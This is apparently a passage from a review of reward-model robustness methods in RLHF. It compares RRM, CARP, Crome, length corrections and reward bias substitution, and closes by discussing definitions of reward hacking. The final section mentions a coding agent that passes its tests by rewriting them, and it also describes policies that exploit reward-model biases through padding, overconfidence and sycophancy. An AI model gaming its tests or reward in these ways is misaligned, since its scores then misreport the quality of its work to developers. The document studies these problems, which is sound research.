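The advantage of about five points over RRM appears in all four comparisons, and the runs varied by only one to four points. The advantage largely disappears in the trained policies. After DPO, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.5% with the ordinary reward model, 39.5% with RRM and 40.6% with prioritised pairs, and the difference between the last two is within the variation between runs. The gap was somewhat larger with best-of-32 sampling, at 41.1% for RRM and 44.7% for prioritised pairs.

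We can't tell from these results how much the decomposition itself contributes. If the unreported weight on the original prompt is high, d is almost the total gap, and the method amounts to training on whatever pairs are currently hard for the model. Mao and colleagues describe this simpler approach but leave it out of their benchmark comparison, though it would have been the most informative baseline.

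The method can also succeed by avoiding difficult prompts. On the constructed dataset with reversed labels and added length instructions, prioritising pairs raised accuracy from 46.4% to 51.6%, close to the 52.0% for the original pairs alone. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the method favouring the original pairs, which were harder to learn. This prevented most of the drop in accuracy, but it doesn't show that the model learned to reverse its preference when the instruction called for it.

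### Predicting the prompt from the response

Lu and colleagues turn their decoder, which predicts a representation of the prompt from the response, into a training method called CARP. Let s be the decoder's prediction error for a response. They add the difference in errors to the reward gap inside the loss:

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) + k [ s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻) ] ).

Here k sets the strength of the correction. If the whole expression inside σ has to match the human preferences, the fitted reward equals the ordinary reward minus k · s, so the model learns to score a response lower when the prompt is hard to recover from it. A pair counts for more in training when the chosen response has the lower error, and for less when it has the higher error.

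In the earlier tests, this signal detected rewrites that added padding or flattery, but it did no better than chance at telling chosen responses from rejected ones. Lu and colleagues argue that the correction helps on average, but this assumes that chosen responses usually have the lower error, and the difference was slight on the training data.

The reported settings are also surprising. For the 9-billion-parameter model, k is 64,000, and the correction switches off if the chosen response's error exceeds the rejected response's by more than 0.005. If both numbers use the same units, an error difference just below that limit shifts the gap by almost 320, while a gap of 10 is enough to bring the loss close to zero. The correction would then act mostly as a filter. The model would learn almost nothing from many pairs in which the chosen response has the higher error, and would train at full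 strength on pairs in which it has the lower error. Lu and colleagues turn the correction on only after the model has learned ordinary preferences in a first pass through the data.

Lu and colleagues added the cut-off because the decoder tends to treat refusals as off topic. It affected about 7% of pairs but didn't fully solve the problem, and accuracy on Safety still fell from 89.7% to 88.2% for the 9B model and from 83.2% to 79.1% for the 2B model.

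Overall RewardBench accuracy, weighted by the number of pairs, rose from 83.2% to 86.8% for the 9B model, compared with 85.9% for RRM. For the 2B model, RRM did better (75.5% against 74.5%). The effect on responses selected by best-of-8 sampling was small. The length-controlled win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9%, the raw win rate stayed at 41.0%, and the average length fell by 56 characters.

A more specific test used lengthened versions of good responses, some of which drifted slightly off topic. The ordinary 9B reward model preferred the on-topic version 50.0% of the time, which is no better than chance, and the CARP model preferred it 64.2% of the time. Reward models easily recognise a response to an unrelated prompt, but the ordinary model couldn't detect a slight drift in this test. The test covered about 100 responses, so each percentage has a standard error of roughly five points.

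### Directing attention to the prompt

Dou and colleagues intervene inside the network. Their method, AttnRM, first asks a language model which parts of the context matter for judging the response. During training, it then maximises

log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) + (β/2)( Z⁺ + Z⁻ ) − (γ/2)( J⁺ + J⁻ ).

Z is the average attention to the relevant parts of the context from the position where the model computes its score, and J measures how unevenly that attention is spread. The superscripts mark the chosen and rejected responses. Without the penalty on J, the model could raise Z by attending heavily to a few words.

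The added terms reward attention to the prompt equally for both responses, so they contain no information about which one should score higher. They can help only if a model that attends more to the prompt also uses it better, which is not guaranteed because a transformer can pass information about the prompt through other positions.

Dou and colleagues tested the result in full reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm. They compared policies trained on AttnRM with those trained on an ordinary reward model.

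| Task | AttnRM wins | Tie | AttnRM loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogue | 36% | 44% | 20% |
| Helpful dialogue | 38% | 40% | 22% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 62% | 9% | 29% |

The advantage was largest for summaries, which fits the method's purpose, because judging a summary requires its source text. The reward model's accuracy on preference data from other sources improved much less, from 58.8% to 60.7% on average. Small gains can matter during reinforcement learning, where the same error affects the policy repeatedly.

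An ablation suggests that encouraging attention to the relevant text helps. When AttnRM encouraged attention to the whole context, it won 57.5% of the comparisons that were not ties, compared with 63.8% when GPT-4o selected the relevant parts. All of these experiments used one base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and win rates don't measure whether the scores now change in the right direction when the prompt changes.

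### Changing one quality at a time

Responses borrowed from other prompts are obviously wrong. Srivastava and colleagues add pairs in which both answers are on topic and differ in only one quality. Their method, Crome, uses a language model to list the qualities that matter for a given question, such as factual accuracy or clarity, and then to rewrite an answer so that it is better or worse in one of them. For instance, the model might remove the explanation of why neither Sydney nor Melbourne became the capital from an answer about Canberra, and the original would be the preferred answer.

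Such rewrites can introduce a new shortcut, because an answer with more explanation is usually longer. To prevent this, Srivastava and colleagues also place the same two answers under an unrelated question and label them a tie. A reward model that favors the longer answer will get the tie wrong. They make ties from the original pairs in the same way, and keep only the added pairs that an ordinary reward model predicts incorrectly or with low confidence.

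The table gives average RewardBench accuracy for reward models that score one response at a time.

| Base model | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

Crome's advantage over RRM came mostly from Safety, where it led by 6.5 to 10.9 points. On Chat Hard, RRM was slightly better with the two larger models. This would make sense if RRM teaches a model to reject responses that don't address the prompt, while Crome teaches it to notice flaws in responses that do.

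Crome was also more stable under rewording. reWordBench applies 23 kinds of edits that should not change which response is preferred, and Crome's 9B pairwise model was more accurate than the models it was compared with on 21 of them. In best-of-32 sampling, GPT-4 rated Crome's selected response better than RRM's in 45% of cases and worse in 22%, with ties in the rest.

In an ablation, the rewritten answers alone were less effective than the rewrites combined with any kind of tie. Ties seem to matter more in Crome than in RRM, probably because Crome has no borrowed losing responses, so only the ties discourage response-only shortcuts.

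The method depends on the language model that writes the data. If that model omits an important quality or gets a fact wrong, the reward model will learn the mistake. Using Gemma 3 27B, a weaker, openly available model, to write the data reduced the gain but did not remove it. The pairwise 9B reward model reached 85.2% with data from Gemma and 87.8% with data from Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with about 82.5% for RRM. The accompanying theory is less reassuring because it assumes that improving a quality such as clarity leaves spurious features such as length unchanged. The method includes ties because this assumption is often false.

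### Prompts under which the rejected response is right

A reward model can rank all of these methods' training pairs correctly without reversing its preference between two sensible responses when the prompt changes. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires such reversals. The method starts from near misses, which are responses that answer the question but violate part of the instruction. For example, a response with three bullet points should lose to a corrected version with two if the prompt asks for exactly two, but should beat that version if the prompt asks for three.

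For each near miss, a stronger language model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) writes a natural prompt that the response does satisfy. The dataset then contains the same two responses under both prompts, with opposite labels. As in the earlier example with the one-word and essay prompts, a reward that ignores the prompt can't do better than guessing across the two pairs.

Few failures can be used to make reversed pairs. Wang and colleagues excluded responses with factual errors, unsafe content or missing parts, because no genuine prompt would make them right. From 2,000 prompts and 6,000 responses, they obtained 1,443 ordinary correction pairs and 282 reversed ones. In a blind check of 200 held-out examples, at least two of three annotators agreed with the reversed preference in 99% of cases and found 91% of the new prompts natural.

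A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on these pairs with DPO, so the reward is implicit in the policy. The table shows how often the model correctly ranked the responses in 146 held-out pairs under each prompt.

| Training pairs | Original prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections only | 99.3% | 6.8% |
| Corrections, 282 of them duplicated | 99.3% | 6.8% |
| Corrections and 282 mechanical reversals | 95.9% | 32.9% |
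| Corrections and 282 matched reversals | 100.0% | 62.3% |

A reward model that ignored the prompt and was right 99.3% of the time under the original prompts would be right only 0.7% of the time under the new ones. The model trained on corrections alone came close to this result. It had mostly learned that the near misses were bad responses, rather than bad answers to particular prompts. The model trained with matched reversals was right under both prompts for 62.3% of the response pairs.

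The mechanical reversals changed the violated constraints in the original prompt without considering what the response had achieved. They helped about half as much, so opposite labels alone don't explain the result. Wang and colleagues don't claim a complete reversal of preference, and the average margin in favour of the right response was only 0.011 under the new prompts, compared with 0.293 under the original prompts. Results were similar when another language model, Kimi K2.6, wrote and checked the test prompts, with 61.6% correct.

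On IFBench, a test of precise instructions, the average response grew from 1,584 to 5,920 tokens after training on corrections alone, but only to 2,565 with the reversals. The policy may have written longer responses to cover as many constraints as possible, which earns less reward when the reversed pairs are included. Accuracy improved modestly, from 34.4% to 35.5% on IFBench. On IFEval, a similar test, it rose from 87.8% to 88.8% in a comparison over three runs.

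Mao and colleagues' dataset also gave the same responses opposite labels under different prompts, but ordinary training on it made the reward model worse. Their reversed pairs all depended on one of two sentences about length, whereas Wang and colleagues' prompts described whatever each response had done. Reversed pairs also made up a larger share of Mao and colleagues' data. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of reversed pairs from about 20 to 30 per 100 corrections, IFBench accuracy fell below that of training on corrections alone.

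The same kind of data could train a separate reward model, though this experiment didn't test that. *RMGAP* builds its test items similarly, by writing a realistic prompt for an existing response without naming the style the prompt should elicit. Language-model judges score the prompts, and a set of prompts stays in the benchmark only if it averages at least 7 out of 10 on each of three criteria. Developers could use this procedure to produce training pairs about style, whereas Wang and colleagues concentrated on checkable constraints.

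### Assumptions and costs

The methods differ in where they get information about the prompt, and each fails in a different place.

| Method | Main assumption | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| RRM (Liu and colleagues) | A response written for the prompt beats any borrowed one | 3.4 times as many training pairs, plus filtering |
| Prioritised pairs (Mao and colleagues) | A preference that persists under other prompts is a bias | Scoring each pair under extra prompts, sometimes repeatedly |
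| CARP (Lu and colleagues) | A good response reveals its prompt | 60,000 generated responses and a small decoder |
| AttnRM (Dou and colleagues) | More attention to relevant text leads to better use of it | A language model to mark relevant text |
| Crome (Srivastava and colleagues) | A language model knows which qualities matter and can change one at a time | Generating and checking rewritten answers |
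| Matched reversals (Wang and colleagues) | The near miss is right under the new prompt | About 2,500 calls to a stronger model, or 5 million tokens |

RRM is the easiest to apply, because it needs no other language model and no list of biases. Prioritised training avoids artificial labels, but it can only select from the pairs in the dataset. If no pair's preference depends on a particular kind of request, changing the order of training won't teach the reward model to take that kind of request into account. Crome and the matched reversals add the missing information, but they rely on another model's judgement. Developers could also combine these methods. For example, reversed pairs could teach a reward model to follow explicit requests, while Crome's rewrites covered accuracy.

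The evidence comes from models with at most 9 billion parameters, and mostly from RewardBench, whose accuracy figures don't necessarily predict how a policy will behave. Apart from Dou and colleagues' PPO runs, the tests on policies used best-of-n sampling or DPO, which both optimise less strongly against the reward model than a long reinforcement-learning run does. Best-of-64 sampling only selects from responses that the language model already produces, and DPO in these experiments used a fixed set of responses that the reward model had labelled once. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps producing new responses and moves towards those that score well. When Baldo and colleagues retrained their counselling reward model to remove known faults, the policy found new ones within 200 steps. RRM, prioritised training, CARP and Crome have not yet been tested in this way.

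## Does correcting one bias at a time work?

A developer who knows that a reward model scores long responses too highly can correct for length directly, without changing how the model uses the prompt. Such corrections usually shrink the targeted bias on the data used to measure it. But the policy trained on the corrected score can still get worse, because its responses differ from those in that data and may change in ways that nobody measured.

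### Taking length out of the score

The simplest correction is a length penalty:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − α · L(y),

where L(y) is the number of tokens in the response and α sets the strength of the penalty. If a reward model adds 0.002 for every token, α = 0.002 cancels the bonus. The penalty is the same under every prompt, so it can correct the prompt-free reward, b(y), but it can't teach the model that one user wants an essay and another a single word.

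*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) separates length from quality while training the reward model. The model has two output layers, or heads, and the Bradley–Terry loss applies to the sum of their scores. Extra terms in the loss push the length head's score towards a perfect correlation with length and the quality head's score towards zero correlation. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality head.

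This reduced the rank correlation between score and length from 0.422 to 0.008 on held-out pairs from OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. A plain length penalty also improved the trained policies' quality at a given length, as judged by GPT-4, but less than the two heads did.

### Zero correlation can hide a preference

The quality head still tended to score longer responses higher. It agreed with people in 82.4% of the pairs where they preferred the longer response, but in only 45.4% of the pairs where they preferred the shorter one. For the ordinary reward model, the figures were 86.8% and 39.3%. People preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs, so the quality head must have scored the longer response higher in about 73% of all pairs, compared with about 78% for the ordinary model.

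The correlation between length and score can be zero even if the reward model favors longer responses to the same prompt, because Chen and colleagues calculated it across responses to all prompts together. Suppose one prompt has responses of 100 and 200 words that score 1 and 2, and another has responses of 300 and 400 words that score 0.5 and 1.5. The correlation across the four responses is zero, but the longer response to each prompt scores 1 point higher. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't constrain the prompt offset a(x), so a reward model can satisfy the extra terms by lowering its scores for prompts that tend to get long answers, without changing which response it prefers for any prompt.

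We can't tell whether 73% is too high. Labelling errors pull the human figure towards 50%, so the longer response may be the better one in more than 66% of pairs. We can't tell from the near-zero correlation either.

The same problem affects PRISM, a method from *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that corrects for several features at once. It measures length and variety of vocabulary with simple rules, and uses GPT-4o to rate sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. During training, it penalises the squared correlation between the reward and each feature within a batch. Another term requires the reward gap between two responses to be larger, by at most 0.1, when their features are similar.

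A PRISM model based on Llama 3 8B reached 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary reward model with the same base. On RM-Bench, a PRISM model's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. But its accuracy there fell from 90.6% on the Easy comparisons to 46.9% on the Hard ones, where the worse response has the more elaborate style, so it still strongly favoured elaborate style. Penalising a correlation with helpfulness, as PRISM does, is also questionable because it could remove part of what the reward model is supposed to measure.

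### Changing the training instead of the score

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, give less weight to training pairs whose ranking depends on surface features. They use rules to rewrite the chosen response with different formatting, wording or tone but the same content. They then measure how much the rewrites change the reward gap, and add a penalty for any that reverse the preference. If s is the result, the pair's weight is

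w = max(0.1, 1 − s).

A pair whose gap moves by 0.5 on average, without a reversal, thus gets half the usual weight.

This raised the accuracy of a Qwen3-4B reward model on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons from 41.3% to 50.0%. When the weights are calculated matters, because a reward model's shortcuts develop during training. When Liu, Miao and colleagues calculated them only once, before training, Hard accuracy fell to 38.5%. The method can detect only the features that its rules change. The researchers also didn't train a policy on the resulting reward models.

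*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a method meant to work without naming the spurious features. It splits the network's internal representation of a prompt and response into two parts and calculates the reward from only one. A second predictor estimates the human preference from the other part, and training changes the representation to make that predictor fail. A penalty also discourages the part used for the reward from keeping information that isn't needed to predict it.

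In one test, they added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. They also added it to a random 30% of all test responses. On test pairs from the same dataset, the ordinary reward model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than with training on unaltered data, and CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower.

It isn't obvious why the split should produce this result. The phrase predicted the label, so keeping it would have helped the part that determines the reward predict the label too, and nothing in the data marked the phrase as spurious. InfoRM, an earlier method that uses the information penalty without the split, lost 4.0 points, which suggests that much of the protection comes from the penalty.

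Yang and colleagues also used PPO to train policies for mathematics. The table gives the policies' average accuracy on five sets of maths problems from outside the training data. GoalRM is another earlier method of improving the representation.

| Reward model | Accuracy of the reward model | Accuracy of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| GoalRM | 82.2% | 88.5% |
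| CausalRM | 85.6% | 89.6% |

Before PPO, the policy's accuracy was 80.0%. InfoRM resisted the planted phrase in dialogue and was almost as accurate as the ordinary model in maths, but the maths policy trained with it collapsed. GoalRM was the least accurate reward model but produced the second-best policy. Tests on a fixed set of responses would not have predicted either result.

### The data used for checking and the policy's own responses

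Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, in *Reward Bias Substitution*, explain why such tests can mislead. They start with a set of responses on which developers measure a reward model's biases, which they call the audit distribution. On these audit data, they approximate the reward as a weighted sum of measurable features φ₁, φ₂ and so on, with weights g₁, g₂ and so on. To remove feature i, they subtract its contribution:

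r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − gᵢ · φᵢ(x, y).

If we refit the weighted sum on the same data, the weight on feature i is zero and the other weights are unchanged. The correction will therefore always pass a check on the audit data.

The policy's responses may differ from the audit data by lying in a range where the estimated weight is wrong. Suppose a reward model's score is −((words − 300)/100)², which peaks at 300 words. On audit responses spread evenly around 200 words, the score rises by about 2 points per 100 words, so the correction subtracts 2 points per 100 words. If the policy writes 400-word responses, the uncorrected score is already falling at a rate of 2 points per 100 words at that length, and the correction increases the rate to 4.

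Features can also be correlated in the policy's responses. If its longer answers contain more hedging, a reward for length indirectly encourages hedging, and removing that reward makes the policy sound more confident. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for a correction that shifts optimisation onto another spurious feature without improving the true reward. They classify a correction by comparing the policies trained before and after it.

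| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The class can also depend on the audit data, because different data give different estimates of gᵢ. In the example with the peak at 300 words, audit responses of around 400 words would have led the developers to add a length bonus instead of a penalty.

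### What the theorem proves

Their main theorem is that, for any score calculated from the audit data, such as benchmark accuracy or the correlation with length, a correction can have the same score whether it leads to success, contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection. This is true even if the evaluators know the true reward of every audit response.

The proof gives an example with three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The reward is their sum, the true reward is quality alone, and the correction removes length. The example has four cases, which use the same audit data and differ only in the reference policy. In every case, each feature of the policy's responses follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, but the correlations between length and the other two features vary from case to case.

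Under the KL-penalised objective, a bonus for length raises average quality by the correlation between length and quality, divided by β. Removing the bonus reverses that effect. The same is true of a bonus for confidence. The table gives the results for β = 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
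| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The third case is a poor example of substitution because confidence falls, so the corrected policy shows less of both spurious features. It still counts as redirection because any change does under the definition.

The comparison also keeps β fixed, although removing length weakens the total optimisation pressure. In the third case, the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy drops from 2.1 to 1. If developers lowered β until the corrected policy was as far from the reference policy as the original one, average quality would be 1.45, compared with 1.10 before the correction.

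Both problems disappear if the correlation between length and confidence is −0.5 instead of 0.5. Confidence then rises after the correction, and quality falls from 1.10 to 1.05 even at the same KL divergence. The theorem therefore still holds, but the example shows that a fair test of a correction should compare policies at the same KL divergence as well as at the same β.

The normal distributions and the simple sum only make the calculation easy, but the theorem does depend on the audit data differing from the reference policy's responses. If the audit data come from the reference policy and β is known, developers can weight each response by exp(r/β) to estimate what the trained policy would produce. In practice, the estimate soon becomes unreliable. At β = 0.1, a response that scores 1 point higher than another gets 22,000 times as much weight, so a few responses determine the result.

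The theorem also shows only that such cases exist, not how common they are. A benchmark could still be useful to a developer who always trains similar policies. But there is evidence that benchmarks can fail in practice too. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy after PPO.

A second theorem states that measuring the true reward and every listed spurious feature in both policies' responses is enough to identify the class. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since those measurements define the classes. But developers have neither a complete list of spurious features nor direct access to the true reward.

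### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues tested their argument by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B minus λ points for every 100 tokens. They did four runs for each of λ = 0, 4 and 8.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
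| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the level of the original model, so the penalty caused the decline. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the correction had worked.

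The cause of the overconfidence is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues attribute it to optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. Their explanation is plausible because this reward model was one of the five that Fein and colleagues found to penalise hedges even on wrong answers. Hedges also use tokens, so the length penalty discouraged them too.

But the penalty was not an estimate of this reward model's length bias. In the same five models, Fein and colleagues had found only a weak average correlation between length and score among responses to the same prompt, but at λ = 8, shortening a response from 204 to 170 tokens gains 2.7 points, while β was only 0.02. The policy may have left out information that it needed to answer correctly, and short answers may sound more confident however the reward model scores them. Training with the length penalty but without the reward model's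 score would help separate these explanations.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that a strong length penalty can do serious harm that doesn't show up in response length or MMLU scores. It is weaker evidence that removing an accurately measured length bias would do the same.

A length penalty might also affect sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and prompt, so a length penalty would favour endorsement. In the GRPO experiment, however, the penalty had no statistically significant effect on sycophancy.

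### Testing published corrections again

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published corrections on five reward models, using best-of-n sampling. One correction, by Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve to how score varies with length, then subtracts it from the score. On AlpacaEval, this reduced the average absolute correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across all responses.

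Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four leading reward models all ended up with a negative correlation, and for three of them it was stronger than the original correlation. Length-controlled win rates fell below the baseline in two cases and rose in two others. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy dropped by 3.6 points in one case. Best-of-n sampling depends on the correlation among responses to the same prompt, which the pooled correlation again did not show. Developers can avoid this mistake by subtracting each prompt's average from both the scores and the features before estimating the correction.

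The other correction, by Fein and colleagues, removes a direction that tracks the unwanted feature from the reward model's internal representation. It did better and still improved the selected responses for four of the five reward models.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on reducing biases in preference learning and found that none had the evidence needed to certify success. For five methods, quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the new tests. Another 12 papers reported better policies but didn't track a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining 13 didn't measure the quality of a trained policy or of selected responses. None of the 30 measured how confident the policies became.

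The 30 methods did not necessarily fail, because the standard is demanding. A method that improved the true reward would still be worth using even if it slightly changed confidence. But a higher benchmark score and a lower correlation with length are not enough to show that a method removed one bias without creating another.

### Methods that use the prompt

The theorem covers corrections that target one named feature, whereas RRM and CARP change how the reward model relates responses to prompts. Lamparth and colleagues don't count RRM among such corrections because its guarantee rests on causal assumptions, including the rule that a response written for another prompt always loses.

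The argument about audit data also applies to these methods. The proof depends only on the scores before and after the correction, not on how the developers obtained them. If training on borrowed responses changed the reward from the sum of length, confidence and quality to the sum of confidence and quality, the table would be the same. A gain on RewardBench is therefore not enough to certify RRM, CARP or any other method.

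The risk of substitution may be smaller, however, because RRM's borrowed responses weaken every response-only shortcut at once, whereas a length penalty leaves a bonus for confidence in place. A policy would then have more to gain from features that depend on the prompt, such as agreeing with the user or repeating words from the question. CARP might encourage repetition because restating the prompt makes it easier to recover from the response. The best-of-n and DPO tests of RRM tracked win rates and length, which is better evidence than a benchmark score, but they didn't measure these prompt-dependent features.

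### What adequate checks would cost

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model on at least two reference policies from different model families, using best-of-n sampling or a short reinforcement-learning run. Developers should report correctness and changes in length, confidence and sycophancy, along with the spread of the scores before and after the correction. The spread matters because doubling every score leaves ranking accuracy unchanged but affects the policy in the same way as halving the KL penalty weight β.

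Best-of-n sampling makes this practical. With 500 prompts, 64 samples per prompt and two reference policies, a developer generates 64,000 responses and scores each one with the original and the corrected reward model. Each reward model's top-scoring response for each prompt and reference policy is then selected, which leaves at most 2,000 responses to study. If three people compare the two selected responses for each prompt and reference policy, they make 3,000 judgements. Where the questions have known answers, a program can check correctness instead.

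Human judgement is likely to be the main expense. A language model could replace the human raters, but Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language models' judgements about length and vagueness often differed from people's. A model that shares the reward model's bias could approve the change the check is meant to detect.

A sample of 500 questions can detect only large effects. The difference between two accuracies has a standard error of about 3 points, which is small enough to detect the drop on TriviaQA but too large to detect a drop of 3 points. Tracking more features also produces more false alarms. With three independent features and a 5% false-positive rate for each, at least one will appear to have changed in 14% of cases even if none has.

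Best-of-n also applies only moderate optimisation. With 64 samples, the KL divergence from the reference policy is at most about 3.2, and a long reinforcement-learning run can go much further. Repeating the test with reinforcement learning for two reward models, two reference policies and four seeds takes 16 training runs, which is feasible for a 3-billion-parameter model but expensive for a large one. A developer could use best-of-n to reject poor corrections and reserve reinforcement learning for the final candidate.

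If quality falls, developers can repeat the best-of-n test with only part of the correction. This takes little extra work because they can reuse the same responses. If half the correction improves quality compared with the original score but the full correction lowers it, the full correction was too strong. If every partial correction also lowers quality, the feature may have carried real information about quality.

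None of these tests covers features missing from the list. For example, nobody had a reason to count uses of the word "goblin" before ChatGPT began to mention goblins. Developers can reduce the risk of missing such a feature by comparing the frequency of every word and opening phrase in the responses before and after the correction, which requires no list and almost no compute.

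## How does this shortcut relate to other kinds of reward hacking?

Researchers use the term "reward hacking" both for a policy that starts to mention goblins and for a coding agent that passes its tests by rewriting them, because in each case the score rises without the improvement it was meant to measure. But the two have different causes and need different remedies. Counting words can reveal the first problem but would miss the second. Definitions of reward hacking also differ on whether padded answers count.

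### What counts as reward hacking?

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe reward hacking as a fault in a designer's written objective, which has an easy solution that formally maximises it but perverts the designer's intent. Their example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it finds no messes, so it disables its vision.

Padding an answer mostly fits this description, because it is easy, raises the score, and isn't what developers want. But the reward model learned the bonus for length from a limited number of human judgements; no designer wrote it down. Amodei and colleagues treat bad extrapolation from limited feedback as a separate problem, which they call scalable oversight. In their terms, the reward model's error starts as a failure of oversight and becomes reward hacking when a policy exploits it.

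Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected total reward under each function. If J₁ is the proxy and J₂ the true reward, moving from π to π′ raises the score and makes the policy worse. No training run has to make that move. It is enough that the two policies exist.

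This standard is very strict. In the example about Australia's capital, the sound reward model gave the essay a bonus of 1. It scored "Canberra" 3 points above the essay for the user who wanted one word, and the essay 5 points above "Canberra" for the other user. Suppose the true reward for the right response is 4 points higher in both cases, and the two prompts are equally common. The table gives average rewards, counting the worse response to each prompt as 0.

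| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right response to each prompt | 4 | 4 |
| Always the essay | 2.5 | 2 |
| "Canberra", except for 10% essays under the essay prompt | 1.75 | 2.2 |

Switching from the policy in the last row to the one that always writes the essay raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. This pair of rewards is therefore hackable, even though the reward model ranks the responses correctly under both prompts and its best policy is the right one. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if policies may choose at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant. Almost any undeserved bonus for length makes a reward model hackable in this sense, so the definition doesn't separate harmful bonuses from harmless ones.

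More pairs of true and proxy rewards are unhackable when the choice of policies is limited. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are equally important. Rewarding it for only the attic and bedroom is safe, but rewarding it for only the attic is not, because that ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Roughly, a proxy can safely leave out details if together they matter no more than any single detail it keeps. A reward model that ignores the prompt leaves out what the user asked for, which usually matters more than the polish it keeps.

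Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a definition that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, which in RLHF is the model before reinforcement learning. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimised for the proxy earns less true reward R than the base policy:

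J(π, R) < J(π_base, R).

A preference for length can easily meet the condition on correlation, since longer answers are often somewhat better. But the threshold excludes much of what other researchers would call exploitation. Singhal and colleagues trained policies with a reward that only counted tokens, and these policies beat the starting model in 56% to 64% of comparisons. By this definition they did not hack their reward, even though it never depended on the prompt. In Gao and colleagues' curves for best-of-n sampling, the true reward peaks and then falls, returning to its starting level only at four times the KL divergence of the peak. The decline between those points is over-optimisation, but the definition does not count it as reward hacking.

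The condition on correlation is meant to exclude unreasonable proxies, but it can also fail to do so when the true and proxy rewards vary between prompts. Suppose the two responses to an easy prompt have true rewards of 10 and 11, and the two responses to a hard prompt have 0 and 1. A reward model that scores them 11 and 10, then 1 and 0, ranks both pairs backwards. It still meets the condition, with a correlation of 0.98 with the true reward, because it correctly scores the easy prompt's responses above the hard prompt's. Subtracting each prompt's average reward before computing the correlation would give −1.

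Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in five settings, including RLHF. In the RLHF setting, a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. Optimising the proxy without a penalty lowered the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16. Adding the usual KL penalty raised it to 16.81 instead, and a penalty based on a different measure of distance, the χ² divergence, raised it to 16.94. The last two figures are close given the variation between runs.

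The χ² divergence penalises a policy much more than the KL divergence does for making rare behaviour common. For the stock opening that spread from 1% to 60% of responses in the earlier calculation, the KL divergence was 2.1, but the χ² divergence is 35. If the opening had spread from 10% to 94%, the χ² divergence would be only about 8, so this penalty gives less protection against habits the base model already has.

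### Learning the wrong rule and exploiting it

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes reward misspecification from reward hacking. A reward function is misspecified to the extent that its rewards differ from the designer's preferences, and reward hacking means getting high reward by exploiting that difference. For example, if a reward model favours longer responses regardless of the prompt, a strong KL penalty can prevent the policy from exploiting this, but the reward model is still misspecified.

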